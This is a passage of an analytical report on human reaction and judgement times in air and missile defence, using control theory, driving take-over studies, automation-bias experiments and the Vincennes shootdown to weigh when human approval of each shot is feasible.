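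The delay *τ* combines the time a person needs to process what they see with the neuromuscular delay, and it can also include small lags in the machine. It is a net figure, because a person who anticipates the error can cancel part of the delay. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Manual Control II*, a set of engineering lecture slides, gives 0.1 to 0.25 seconds as typical. A more detailed version of the model in the slides separates the delay for perception and thought from a neuromuscular lag of less than 0.2 seconds.

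Muscles can account for a larger share of the delay in steering than in a button press. McRuer and Krendel found that *τ* falls by about 0.08 seconds for each extra radian per second in the range of frequencies the person has to follow, or about 0.2 seconds for a signal with frequencies up to 2.5 radians per second. They attribute the reduction mainly to the person tensing their muscles.

The model also shows how strongly a person can correct before the loop becomes unstable. Suppose the target stays still, so that only the person's corrections change the error, *e*. The model then becomes

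d*e*/d*t* = −*ω*c · *e*(*t* − *τ*)

At the edge of stability, the error swings back and forth without growing or shrinking, like cos *ωt*. Putting that into the equation gives

*ω* sin *ωt* = *ω*c cos(*ωt* − *ωτ*)

A cosine delayed by a quarter of a cycle is a sine, so the two sides match when *ωτ* = π/2 and *ω* = *ω*c. Stronger corrections make the swings grow, and weaker ones let them die away. The loop is therefore stable only if

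*ω*c · *τ* < π/2

A delay of a quarter of a swing is enough to reach this limit, rather than the half swing in the general rule for loops, because the person's correction sets a speed and the resulting change in position lags by another quarter of a swing.

With a delay *τ* of 0.3 seconds, *ω*c must stay below 1.571 / 0.3, or about 5.2 radians per second. Adding a 3-second transmission delay, as with a remote arm on the Moon, raises *τ* to 3.3 seconds and lowers the limit to about 0.48 radians per second, so the operator can correct only one-eleventh as strongly.

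| | *τ* = 0.3 s | *τ* = 3.3 s |
|---|---|---|
| Stability limit for *ω*c | 5.2 rad/s | 0.48 rad/s |
| Time for one swing at that limit | 1.2 s | 13.2 s |
| Highest *ω*c without oscillation | 1.2 rad/s | 0.11 rad/s |

The last row of the table uses another result from the model, that a correction settles without oscillating only if *ω*c · *τ* is no more than 1/e, or about 0.37. Skilled operators accept some oscillation but keep well inside the stability limit. In one set of measurements with a delay of 0.18 seconds, their *ω*c was a little under 5 radians per second, compared with a limit of 8.7.

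A target can also move too quickly to follow. When its fastest movements approach about 0.8 of the stability limit, people correct much more weakly, because strong corrections would make the error larger than leaving the stick alone. With a delay of 0.3 seconds, this happens when the target weaves about once every 1.5 seconds. If the same rule holds with the extra 3 seconds of delay, a target that weaves once every 16 seconds is too fast to follow.

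These are results for trained, motivated people who give the task their full attention. A tired gunner would probably do worse.

### A single approval

An officer who approves a shot does not steer the gun. The gun's computer closes the inner loop, and the officer gives one answer. No series of corrections can build into an oscillation, so the limit on *ω*c does not apply. The time for the approval is simply a sum:

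approval time = seeing the request + judging the target + choosing an answer + neuromuscular delay + any transmission delay

Shortening the delay by a tenth of a second therefore helps a gunner who steers by hand much more than an officer who approves a shot. For the gunner, cutting *τ* from 0.3 to 0.2 seconds raises the stability limit from 5.2 to 7.9 radians per second, an increase of 50 per cent. The same cut saves an officer with 7 seconds to approve a shot about 1.4 per cent of that time.

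A 3-second transmission delay would also affect the gunner and the officer differently. The gunner would find it nearly impossible to follow a weaving target. The officer's answer would come 3 seconds later, which might be too late for a fast missile but would do no harm with 40 seconds to spare.

Evidence that people are too slow to aim a gun therefore does not show that they are too slow to authorise firing it. The crossover model describes tracking, so it cannot be used to determine whether people can authorise fire in time. MIT OpenCourseWare warns that modelling people is "notoriously problematic" outside manual control and tracking tasks, which it says has implications for supervisory control. No formula as simple as *ω*c · *τ* < π/2 gives the time an officer needs to tell an airliner from a missile.

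### Cummings's half second

Mary Cummings, an engineering professor and former US Navy F/A-18 pilot, writes in Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019) that some defences fire automatically because people often cannot respond in time to threats such as incoming rockets. She attributes this to an inherent human limitation called "neuromuscular lag", and says that even someone paying perfect attention needs about half a second "to see a problem and then act accordingly".

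Half a second is a reasonable figure for that whole process. It is longer than the 0.32 to 0.385 seconds estimated for a button press with no choice. Hick's law with the constants above gives 0.39 seconds for two buttons and 0.6 seconds for seven. A person who has to notice a problem, rather than wait for a light, could easily take half a second or more.

The name is misleading, however, because her description covers both seeing and acting. The neuromuscular delay for a button press is about 60 to 150 milliseconds, or 12 to 30 per cent of half a second. Seeing the problem and deciding what to do take the other 350 to 440 milliseconds. The crossover model may have encouraged the loose usage, since it combines both parts in a single *τ*.

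Some engagements are too short for any human response. A grenade fired from 100 metres leaves a third of a second for the whole defence. Even with no neuromuscular delay, an officer would need more than 200 milliseconds to respond to a light, which requires no judgement. The neuromuscular delay is therefore not the reason a human is too slow in this case.

Rockets, the threat that Cummings mentions, usually take much longer to arrive. The shortest warning that Israeli residents get of rockets from Gaza is 15 seconds, and half a second is about 3 per cent of that. The operators of a defence have less time than the residents, but a half-second response would still use only a small part of the time available in most cases. If people are too slow to approve these shots, it must be mainly because they need time to understand what they are looking at.

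## The time needed to judge a target

To approve a shot, the officer has to judge whether the signal is right as well as respond to it, because a console can show the same "hostile" label for an airliner as for a missile. Reaction-time experiments don't include this judgement, since their participants have no reason to doubt the signal.

### Skills, rules and knowledge

Jens Rasmussen, a Danish engineer who studied how people run industrial plants, described three kinds of behaviour in *Skills, Rules, and Knowledge* (1983). In skill-based behaviour, a person carries out a practised action, such as keeping a car in its lane, without thinking about it. In rule-based behaviour, the person recognises a familiar situation and applies a rule learned for it. In knowledge-based behaviour, no rule fits, so the person has to work out what is going on, think of possible actions and predict what each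 would do.

All three can occur at a weapon console. Pressing a lit button is skill-based. Treating a fast, approaching contact as hostile because it gave no friendly reply is rule-based. If the contact has also just left an airport that airliners use, the officer needs knowledge-based reasoning to consider what would explain both facts and what evidence would settle the matter.

Reasoning like this is slow because it goes step by step. To apply a rule, an officer has to do little more than recognize the situation, but when reasoning, the officer can keep only a few explanations in mind, and checking each one may require another look at the screen or a call to someone else. How long this takes depends on the problem, and Rasmussen gave no standard times.

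Time pressure therefore favours rules. But if the officer applies the same rule as the computer to the same radar data, approval adds a delay and almost always repeats the computer's answer, including any errors. The officer is most useful when the rule does not fit, but also needs the most time then. The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado had a minute to decide and followed their training.

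Experience lets people rely more on recognition and less on reasoning. *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?* (Lu, Coster and de Winter, 2017) cites a 1988 experiment in which radiologists saw X-ray images for a quarter of a second. They detected 70 per cent of the obvious cancers and 30 per cent of the subtle ones, compared with 98 and 74 per cent when they had unlimited time. Experts can thus judge some things at a glance, but the extra time helped most with the subtle cancers.

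### How long drivers need to understand a scene

Mica Endsley, an American engineer, divides situation awareness into three levels: perception of what is present, comprehension of what it means and projection of what it will do next. An officer who reads a contact's range and altitude correctly has perceived it. Knowing that it is an airliner is comprehension, and expecting it to keep climbing and pass overhead is projection. Researchers often measure situation awareness by freezing a simulator, blanking its screens and asking people what was there.

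Lu and colleagues used a similar method to find out how much time a driver needs to take in the traffic when an automated car hands back control. They showed 34 people 24 animated clips of a three-lane motorway, seen from the driver's seat and in three mirrors. The clips lasted 1, 3, 7, 9, 12 or 20 seconds and showed four or six other cars, each staying in its lane at a constant speed. After each clip, the participants placed the cars on a top-down view of the road, with no time limit, and marked whether each was going slower than their own car, faster, or at the same speed.

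Half the participants saw a longer version of each scene and half a shorter one. Both versions ended at the same moment, so the two groups had to reproduce the same traffic.

| What participants had to reproduce | Viewing time after which more time made no clear difference |
|---|---|
| Which lane each car was in | 3 s |
| How many cars there were | 7 s |
| Where the cars were | 12 s |
| Whether each car was faster or slower | None found; still improving at 20 s |

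In 23 of the 24 scenes, the group that saw the longer clip judged the speeds better. Lu and colleagues explain that people have to find the cars before they can watch how they move. Eye-tracking supported this, because participants checked the mirrors most often in the first few seconds.

Participants who felt they had too little time did not do measurably worse than the others. The experiment was small enough that it could have missed a modest link between feeling rushed and doing worse, but it gives no reason to trust a person's own sense of having seen enough.

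Real drivers probably need more time, because the participants came from an engineering university, were alert and knew what they would have to reproduce, and the simulated cars never braked or changed lanes. Lu and colleagues declined to recommend one warning time for all situations because the time needed depends strongly on the traffic.

### Acting before understanding

Drivers act well before they understand the scene. In a simulator experiment from 2013 that Lu and colleagues describe, drivers looked up from another task 0.5 seconds after the car signalled them to take over, had their hands on the wheel after 1.5 seconds and checked the mirrors after about 3. A driver who needs 7 seconds to register how many cars are nearby may therefore steer for several seconds with incomplete knowledge of the scene. In another experiment, few of the drivers who got 2 seconds' warning dealt safely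 with a hazard, while those who got 5 or 8 seconds did considerably better.

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined the results of 129 studies of how quickly drivers take over in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*. They found shorter average times when the situation was urgent, when the driver had no handheld device or visual task, and when the driver had already taken over once in the same experiment. Drivers also responded faster after a warning by sound or vibration than after a visual warning or none. Zhang and colleagues found no consistent effect of age.

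Another review, *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time*, covers 51 studies and reports a 64.7 per cent reduction from an alert.

These averages can mislead a designer deciding how much time to allow. Zhang and colleagues found that the average and the spread rise together, so a condition that slows the typical driver tends to slow the slowest drivers even more. In a later presentation, *Transition from automated to manual driving*, Martens and Zhang (2020) pointed out that collisions come from the outliers and stressed that the analysis had measured how soon people took over, not how well. An urgent situation may make people act faster without helping them understand it faster.

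### From cars to weapons

One proposal to guarantee weapon operators at least five seconds relies on the experiment by Lu and colleagues, so it matters which of that experiment's results apply to weapons.

The general pattern in the driving experiments probably also applies to an officer judging a target. An officer can press a button before understanding the situation, needs longer when there are more objects to follow, and has to find a contact before judging where it is going. The exact times may differ. The simulated cars' speeds differed from the participant's own by at most 2.5 metres per second (9 kilometres per hour), and participants had to estimate the difference by eye. A radar measures speed directly, so an officer may not need 20 seconds of watching to know which contact is faster. Many officers will also have been following the airspace for some time, unlike a driver who looks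 up from a book.

Other differences make the officer's task harder. Every object in the clips was a car, and none was disguised as something else. The officer has to decide what a contact is and whether it is hostile, which participants in the experiment did not have to do. A driver who is unsure can also brake to gain time, but a crew cannot slow an incoming missile. The driving results therefore give neither a minimum nor a maximum for the time an officer needs to judge a target.

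### How monitoring slows people down

A supervisor who has been watching a machine for hours is at a disadvantage to someone who has been doing the work, partly because attention lapses. During the Second World War, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth investigated why radar operators missed faint echoes. In his two-hour test, people watched a pointer that moved one step every second and occasionally jumped two. They missed about 16 per cent of the double jumps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter in each half-hour after that. A Patriot crew may wait far longer than two hours for something to happen.

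The supervisor can also lose track of events the machine is handling. Lisanne Bainbridge, a British psychologist, described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, then ask a person to watch the automation and take over when it fails. By then the person has had little practice. Bainbridge noted that industrial plant operators arrived in the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing.

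Bainbridge also argued that if a computer makes the decisions because it can weigh more information more quickly than a person, a human supervisor does not have time to check them by repeating its work. The supervisor can only judge whether the answer looks acceptable.

In 1995, Endsley and Esin Kiris tested how automation affects awareness, using a computer that gave advice on a navigation task. When the computer failed, people who had relied on it took longer to make decisions by themselves, and this delay was associated with lower situation awareness. The loss of awareness was smaller when people had kept some control over the decisions, although later experiments have given mixed results. Endsley and Kiris thought the main cause was that people had switched from actively working things out to passively watching.

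A driving experiment indicates how much time this can take. *Minimum time to situation awareness in scenarios involving transfer of control* (Samuel and colleagues, 2016) compared people who drove a simulator throughout with people who took over from automation 4, 6, 8 or 12 seconds before a possible hazard. According to Lu and colleagues, those who took over needed at least 8 seconds to detect a hidden pedestrian hazard as accurately as those who had driven throughout.

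For a weapon, this suggests that one officer can need much longer than another to judge the same request for approval. An officer who has been identifying contacts all morning already knows which ones are airliners, while one whom the console alerts only to request approval to fire has to learn that within the engagement window.

### Automation bias

Even an alert supervisor may accept a machine's recommendation without checking it. This automation bias can lead to errors of commission, in which a person follows bad advice, for example by approving a shot at an airliner that the computer has labelled a missile. It can also lead to errors of omission, in which a person ignores a real threat, such as an incoming missile, because the machine gave no warning.

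In 2004 Cummings applied this research to urgent decisions in *Automation Bias in Intelligent Time Critical Decision Support Systems*. People tend to disregard or not look for evidence against a computer's solution, and Cummings argued that time pressure can make this worse. The paper advised against high levels of automation in settings such as military command, where conditions change and no decision aid is perfectly reliable, and recommended designs that keep the person actively involved.

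Time pressure might have this effect because checking a recommendation takes seconds, while accepting it takes almost no time and is usually correct if the computer is usually right. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) cites a review which found that people made more automation-bias errors when the machine was consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varied. Supervisors may therefore be less likely to catch each error a more accurate computer makes, even though it makes fewer of them.

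### Experiments on checking a machine's advice

Kahn and colleagues tested the bias with a task that resembles identifying a target. They compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 people of similar age and education from nine countries. Participants had 10 or 7 seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. In most trials they then received advice, some of it wrong, that supposedly came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and they could change their answer.

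In the easier trials, where the picture showed enough to check the AI's advice, the advice led members of the public to switch to a wrong answer 9 per cent of the time. The cadets did this less often, and overall they changed their answers only a little more than half as often as the public. They seemed to care more about how thoroughly the adviser had been tested than about whether it was a machine. They changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of trials when the experimenters described the adviser as extensively tested and in 4.6 per cent when they described it as still in testing, but the rates for AI and human advisers were almost the same, at 6.5 and 6.1 per cent.

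Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and experience with AI may explain the cadets' better judgement. A simpler explanation for part of the difference could be that the public were worse at identifying the aircraft and so had good reason to take advice. In practice rounds with no time limit, the cadets identified 77 per cent of the aircraft correctly and the public only 52 per cent, barely better than guessing between two answers.

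Participants also had a protection that weapon crews may lack, because they made their own identification before they saw the advice. The Patriot crew saw the computer's label first. Everyone in the experiment who received advice had worked under a time limit, so the results cannot show how much the time limit contributed to the errors.

*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) describes an experiment, done with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, that found the opposite of automation bias. Soldiers deciding whether to approve air strikes were more willing to do so when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from a computer, especially if the strike would cause a lot of harm to civilians. More detailed information removed the difference. *AI for Military Support* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces the abstract of what appears to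 be the same study, which involved 2,015 Israeli military personnel and a replica of a real targeting system.

This large study of relevant participants counts against the assumption that soldiers will approve whatever a computer proposes. But it compared how far people accepted two sources and did not measure whether they caught a machine's mistakes. A soldier can be more suspicious of a computer and still fail to notice when it is wrong. Shereshevsky also warns that a single study has clear limits.

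Evidence on time pressure itself comes from an experiment on AI advice in pathology, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026). Time pressure did not make automation bias more frequent, but it seemed to make the consequences worse, because participants' answers moved closer to the AI's wrong ones. If soldiers behave similarly, a short deadline would not produce more cases of misplaced trust, but each case could do more damage.

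Checks can be short even when an engagement allows more time. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) repeats reports that some Israeli soldiers had 20 seconds to validate each target from an AI-generated list of 37,000 in Gaza. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of such quick decisions were probably wrong. If the reports are right, the soldiers did not have to decide that quickly because of an incoming weapon. Checking the whole list at 20 seconds per target would take about 206 hours of work, and the army could have assigned more people or taken longer.

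### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The captain, Will Rogers, made the decision himself, minutes after the crew first detected the aircraft. The case is therefore evidence about whether people judge targets correctly when they have more than a few seconds.

The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) contains the findings of Rear Admiral William Fogarty and comments by his superiors. Investigators reconstructed the events from the recordings of Aegis, the combined system of radar, computers and displays on the Vincennes. The ship was already in a gun battle with Iranian boats when the airliner took off.

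| Time (UTC) | Distance to aircraft | Events |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 87 km | The radar detects an aircraft leaving Bandar Abbas, an airport with both military and civilian traffic. The crew label it "unknown, assumed enemy". |
| 06:49 | 74 km | The crew begin radio warnings and get no reply. |
| 06:50 | About 60 km | A sailor reports a military identification signal. The crew label the aircraft an F-14 fighter. |
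| 06:51 | 52 km | The ship tells its commander that it intends to fire at 37 km unless the aircraft turns away. The commander agrees but wants a warning first. An officer tells Rogers that it may be a commercial flight, and Rogers raises a hand in acknowledgement. |
| 06:52 | 37 km | Rogers decides not to fire yet. |
| Just after 06:53:45 | 22–28 km | A sailor reports that the aircraft is descending. It is still climbing. |
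| 06:54:05 | About 20 km | Rogers gives the order to fire. |
| Later that minute | 15 km | Two missiles hit the airliner at 13,500 feet (4,100 metres). |

The captain had less time to judge the aircraft than his ship did. The ship detected it 7 minutes and 5 seconds before the order to fire. Rogers, the captain, had known of a possible threat for about 3 minutes and 40 seconds when the order was given. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, estimated that Rogers had less than a minute to decide, because the gunboats and a jammed gun had taken up most of the captain's attention until then.

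The evidence in those minutes pointed to an airliner. The aircraft climbed steadily, stayed inside its air corridor and sent a civilian identification code throughout. The military signal appeared once, briefly. Investigators thought it had probably come from a military aircraft on the ground, because the sailor had left his equipment set to the airport's position for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew on. He had checked the airline timetable, but the flight had taken off 27 minutes late.

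Fogarty asked a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist why the crew's memories differed so much from the recordings. From their advice, he concluded that stress, fixation on the task and "unconscious distortion of data" may have played a major role. Once the sailor who reported the descent believed the aircraft was an F-14, he seems to have unconsciously made the evidence fit an attack, which the investigators called "scenario fulfillment". The sailor eventually began shouting his reports, partly because he feared the officers had forgotten about the aircraft.

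His own console and the senior air-defence officer's both showed the altitude rising, but the officer passed the reports on to Rogers without looking at his console. According to the recorded figures, the airliner was climbing at about 30 feet per second, so two glances ten seconds apart would have been enough to show a gain of about 300 feet.

The mistaken belief about the aircraft persisted after the engagement. Several of the crew remembered an altitude of about 7,800 feet, which the aircraft did not reach until 33 seconds after the missiles hit, as it fell. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* recounts that Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, at first told the public that the aircraft was diving.

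Kahn and colleagues cite the Vincennes as a case of algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is good. They write that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as an airliner and that the crew rejected this identification. The official report contradicts this. In it, Crowe wrote that Aegis had accurate data but could not identify types of aircraft, which remained a human judgement. Fogarty thought that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the system's data. The officers wrongly trusted what their colleagues told them and did not check it against the displays.

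Fogarty found that time compression played a significant role, and Crowe called the decision window extremely short. Crist thought the false report of a descent might have been pivotal, but Crowe doubted that correct altitude information would have settled the matter. More time might have saved the airliner, but the crew had already missed several minutes of evidence against their belief.

The crew of another American ship had almost as much time and reached a better judgement. The frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles (33 kilometres) to the east, detected the aircraft at 06:48. Its captain noted the altitude, the absence of fighter radar signals and a course that would not bring the aircraft close, and judged that the aircraft was no threat. Two of his crew recalled identifying it as a flight carrying pilgrims. The comparison is imperfect, because the Sides was not in a gun battle and the aircraft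 was not flying towards it.

Fogarty recommended more realistic training with civilian air traffic and a study of how stress affects crews. He also wanted the Navy to consider showing altitude on the ship's large screens, which could not display it as it changed. Crowe suggested adding the word "ascending" or "descending". With that word on the screen, Rogers could have checked the report of a descent at a glance.

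## Does a short window rule out human approval?

Better displays can shorten the time an officer needs to judge a target, but some engagements may be too short for any officer. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* argues that a weapon sometimes works better without a human in the loop, as when a ship's self-defence system has to respond at superhuman speed. Scharre's *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), a study for the Center for a New American Security, is much warier of autonomous weapons, but it accepts that keeping a person in the loop may be "simply not feasible" when engagements outpace human responses.

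Set out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. In some engagements, the human share of the window is shorter than the time a person needs.
2. Nobody can widen the window.
3. Failing to fire costs more than firing wrongly.
4. The machine is reliable enough in that setting.

The conclusion is that crews should give up shot-by-shot approval in those engagements.

The argument depends on all four premises. If the crew can get more time, they can keep human approval. If a wrong shot would do more harm than a missed one, having no time to check is a reason to hold fire. If the machine often misidentifies targets, removing the person removes a needed check on its errors.

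The argument also depends on the assumption that someone will use the weapon. Scharre cites the sociologist Charles Perrow, who studied accidents in complex systems and thought some of these systems were so dangerous that it was best to do without them. A government can choose this when deciding what to buy, but it is too late for a crew with a missile coming at them.

### How much time is too little

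How much time a person needs depends on whether they only have to press a button or also have to judge the target. The evidence supports these rough boundaries for an officer who is already watching the screen:

| Human share of the window | What the officer can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Less than about half a second | Usually nothing | A grenade fired at a vehicle from 100 metres |
| From half a second to somewhere between 3 and 10 seconds | Press a button, but seldom judge the target | A sea-skimming missile that leaves 2 seconds |
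| More than about 10 seconds | Check at least some of the evidence | A slower missile that leaves 40 seconds |

The half-second boundary is the firmer of the two. An officer with a thumb on the only button needs about a third of a second to respond to a light, and somewhat longer with two buttons or an unexpected signal. An officer who is looking elsewhere or has to reach for the control may need more than a second.

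It is much harder to determine how much time an operator needs to exercise judgement. In 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an AI policy advocacy group, proposed that even basic situation awareness takes at least roughly 3 seconds and that gains diminish after about 7. It argues that an operator with 10 seconds or less can't process and override a recommendation, so it makes no difference whether a weapon is in manual or automatic mode.

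The evidence for these figures is weaker than it appears. ARI cites the motorway experiment by Lu and colleagues, but participants in that experiment got better at locating the cars when given more time, up to 12 seconds, and their speed judgements were still improving at 20 seconds. ARI bases the 10-second figure on the Patriot shootdowns and says the crew that hit the British Tornado had less than 10 seconds, but the Ministry of Defence said they had about a minute.

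A 1999 air strike is better evidence that someone can judge a target in about 10 seconds. In Scharre's retelling, an American F-15E crew launched a guided weapon at a suspected radar site in Serbia and steered it using a camera in its nose. The picture cleared 12 seconds before impact, and the crew saw what looked like a church steeple. With 3 seconds left, the weapons officer said he was ditching the weapon and steered it into an empty field. The recording later showed an Orthodox church and nothing clearly identifiable as a radar.

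Recognising the church and deciding what to do therefore took 9 seconds at most. The conditions were good, because the officer was already watching a single object and a steeple is easy to recognise. An unclear radar track would take longer to recognise. People are also more likely to retell a success like this one than a failure. However, an officer who already knows where the nearby airliners are might make good use of 3 seconds.

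Some forces keep human approval even against rockets, the threat Cummings used to illustrate how slow humans are. The American C-RAM system protects bases from rockets, artillery shells and mortar bombs. Its radars find and track incoming rounds, and its software marks a "Do Not Engage Sector" around each friendly aircraft. Scharre quotes an operator who says that a person then verifies that the target is a rocket or mortar round and that no friendly aircraft is in the way, and presses a button to authorise the shot.

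C-RAM shows that approval can fit into a short engagement. It is weaker evidence that judgement can fit, since the operator did not say how long the check takes or how often anyone refuses a shot. A large salvo could also overwhelm an operator who copes well with one rocket at a time. Scharre writes that many countries have bought defences with automatic modes because of such saturation attacks.

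Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, compared 28 air-defence systems and found reported response times of about 6 seconds for several close-in weapons. They doubt that a person can deliberate about a target, and abort if necessary, in that time. But the 6 seconds are the time the machine takes from detecting a target to engaging it, and a person has whatever remains of the window. Against the slower missile with a 50-second window, a machine that needs 6 seconds leaves 44 seconds. If the radar detects a missile only 8 seconds before the last useful moment to fire, the same machine leaves 2 seconds.

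The first premise is therefore true of some engagements. To establish it for a particular engagement, someone has to subtract the time the machine takes from the window and compare the remainder with the time a person needs for that particular judgement, because the speed of the machine or missile alone isn't enough.

### What the neuromuscular delay contributes

Nerves and muscles limit how fast a person can respond, regardless of attention or training. Even the most alert crew could not approve a shot in a tenth of a second.

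Neuromuscular delay rarely determines whether a person can respond in time. Someone waiting for a light needs about 0.22 seconds to see it and issue the command to move, and 0.32 to 0.385 seconds for the whole response. With less than 0.22 seconds available, they would be too late even if their nerves and muscles acted instantly, and with more than 0.385 seconds, they can respond despite the delay. The delay matters only when the time available falls between those two figures, and a grenade travels about 50 metres in that interval.

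A destroyer's captain with 9 seconds to decide may still run out of time, but only because judging the target takes too long.

When human reaction time rules out approval, it also rules out a veto, because a veto takes a full human response too. For example, a vehicle's crew cannot stop a launcher that detects a grenade and fires within a third of a second. They can switch the launcher off before the next grenade, but describing them as "on the loop" for this one wrongly implies that they could have vetoed the shot.

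Missiles that operators can abort in flight, such as Patriot's, are a partial exception because operators can still veto the engagement after launch. The extra time helps little in the shortest engagements, because a launcher defending a vehicle destroys an incoming grenade a fraction of a second after firing, and nobody can recall a gun's shells.

When officers have time to press a button but not to judge, they may approve out of habit, and the approval step then delays firing without providing a check. A veto avoids the delay, but if the machine fires as soon as it is ready instead of waiting for the last useful moment, officers can have even less time to think than they would with approval.

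### Who sets the window

Contrary to the second premise, the length of the window depends largely on people's decisions. A navy decides how high to mount its radars and whether to keep a radar aircraft overhead. Commanders decide how early a crew should start assessing a contact and how many approvals one officer has to give.

Bode and Watts take this objection further, arguing that the stated need for faster reactions has worked much like a "self-fulfilling prophecy" by creating pressure for more automation, which then leaves people further behind. Their own history of the weapons is partly evidence against this. Navies began building close-in guns in the 1970s because their existing defences reacted too slowly to low-flying anti-ship missiles. The attackers' missiles created that need, and no policy on automation would have slowed them or enabled a ship's radar to detect them beyond the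 horizon.

Designers can also reduce the time a person needs, which helps as much as a longer window. Bode and Watts quote Thales, the maker of the Crotale air-defence system, on an infrared camera added in an upgrade. A radar symbol shows that something is there, but the camera lets the operator see whether it is a dangerous aircraft or a toy drone. Thales has an interest in praising its product, but a picture does give the operator evidence that doesn't come from the computer's classification. The Patriot crew who shot down the Tornado had almost no such evidence.

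A crew who detect a missile at 20 kilometres cannot change any of this in the next minute, so the premise is true for them. It is a much weaker defence of the people who equipped the ship. A ministry that says a new weapon must fire automatically because the window is short should also show what a longer window would have cost.

### Which mistake costs more

Whether failing to fire is worse than firing wrongly depends on how likely the contact is to be an attack and on who is in the path of the shot. Let *p* be the probability that the contact is a real attack, *L* the harm if the crew let an attack through, and *K* the harm if they fire at something else. Holding fire has an expected cost of *pL*, and firing has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*K*, assuming that the shot would stop a real attack. Firing is the less harmful choice on average when

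*p* > *K* / (*K* + *L*)

Two disasters in the Persian Gulf suggest values for *L* and *K*. In May 1987, two missiles from an Iraqi jet hit the frigate USS Stark and killed 37 sailors. According to Bode and Watts, the crew had observed the jet for an hour and the captain had decided not to engage it. The next year, the USS Vincennes shot down an airliner with 290 people on board. If *L* is 37 and *K* is 290, a captain who counts every life equally should fire only if the probability of an attack is above 89 per cent.

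The threshold is much lower when nobody is in the path of the shot. Suppose a grenade that hits a vehicle would kill three people, and a mistaken launch by the vehicle's defence would kill 0.1 people on average. Firing is the better choice if the probability that a grenade is incoming is above about 3 per cent. The third premise is easy to accept in this case, and the engagement is too short for a person to respond.

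Few captains would apply the formula as it stands. Admiral Crowe told Congress that a commander's first responsibility was to "the safety of his ship and his crew", which gives sailors' lives extra weight. The formula also leaves out the risk of starting a war. After the Stark failed to stop an attack, the Navy loosened its rules of engagement to give captains more freedom to fire, which made them more likely to fire on a target that posed no threat.

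Defenders of automatic fire can reply that these weapons shoot at objects, not people, and that software can protect friendly aircraft, as C-RAM's does. That protection works if the system can locate the aircraft. Patriot's missile defense is also meant to shoot at objects, but in 2003 it classified a crewed Tornado as a missile.

A weapon that fires without approval can also repeat a mistake. Scharre compares an operator who must approve each shot to a circuit breaker in a financial market, which halts trading before one failure sets off others. Without the operator, a faulty weapon could in the worst case keep firing at the wrong targets until it runs out of ammunition. If it fires every 5 seconds and the crew need 20 seconds to understand the fault and stop the weapon, it will fire about four wrong shots. An estimate of the harm from a single mistaken shot is therefore too low if the same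 fault affects several targets.

Amoroso and Tamburrini accept looser human control for some defensive weapons and for others that operate in very limited surroundings. They object to letting a weapon run unrestrained after activation, especially where civilians are present.

### Reliability in a different setting

The share of a computer's alarms that are right depends on the mix of missiles and aircraft nearby as well as on the computer's accuracy. Suppose a computer recognises 99 per cent of missiles and mistakes 1 per cent of aircraft for missiles. In an attack by 90 missiles with 10 aircraft nearby, it will flag about 89 missiles and is unlikely to flag any aircraft, so almost every alarm will be right. On a quiet day with one missile and 999 aircraft, the same computer will flag about one missile and ten aircraft, so about ten of its eleven alarms will be wrong.

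A good record against missiles at sea is therefore weak evidence of how the same system would perform near an airport, and even weaker evidence of how a different system would perform when looking for people or vehicles on the ground. A missile has to fly fast towards its target to do any harm, which radar can measure, but a fighter standing in a street need not do anything that a civilian wouldn't.

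The software often differs too. ARI points out that older defences such as Aegis and Patriot follow fixed rules, so engineers can trace why an input led to a given output. Engineers train newer systems on examples, and these systems can fail without warning when conditions differ from the examples. Maven, the Pentagon's system for finding targets in images and other data, initially had training data only from the Middle East and Afghanistan. When the US tried to use it in Ukraine after Russia's 2022 invasion, it was of little use until the military added images of Ukraine. An enemy can also cause such failures deliberately. In one test, a few pieces of tape on a stop sign made an image-recognition system read it as a speed limit sign.

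Ramos (2026), who led a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan, makes a similar distinction in *We Shot the Wrong People*. Ramos thinks autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean but not in close combat on the ground, where a person in a window could be hanging laundry or preparing to shoot.

Ramos describes a case that weakens the argument for relying on human judgement. In August 2009, twenty hours into a firefight, Ramos had radio intercepts, sniper reports and confirmation from a machine-gun team, all pointing to the same place. Ramos authorised fire, but it was the wrong place, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos believes a computer that flagged contradictions in the reports might have prevented this. The case supports giving the person a second check, but not Ramos's stronger claim that AI can never replace a soldier's judgement in ground combat, which is a prediction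 about a technology that is changing quickly.

There is little evidence from actual strikes on the ground. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) is an investigation of early American use of AI targeting in Somalia, written for Airwars, which records civilian casualties. Civilian harm increased, and Shabibi found no evidence that the AI had reduced it. The increase may have had other causes, such as a change in the number or type of strikes. But the Somalia case provides no evidence that a machine is reliable enough to fire without approval, and anyone who claims this has to provide some.

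Together, the four premises make a good case for letting a vehicle's defence against grenades fire automatically, at least when nobody is standing nearby. The case is also strong for a ship's last-ditch gun during a missile attack in airspace free of other aircraft. It weakens as the time available for a human decision grows beyond a few seconds, and near civilian air traffic it depends on reliability that the record of 2003 does not support.

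### From interception to attack

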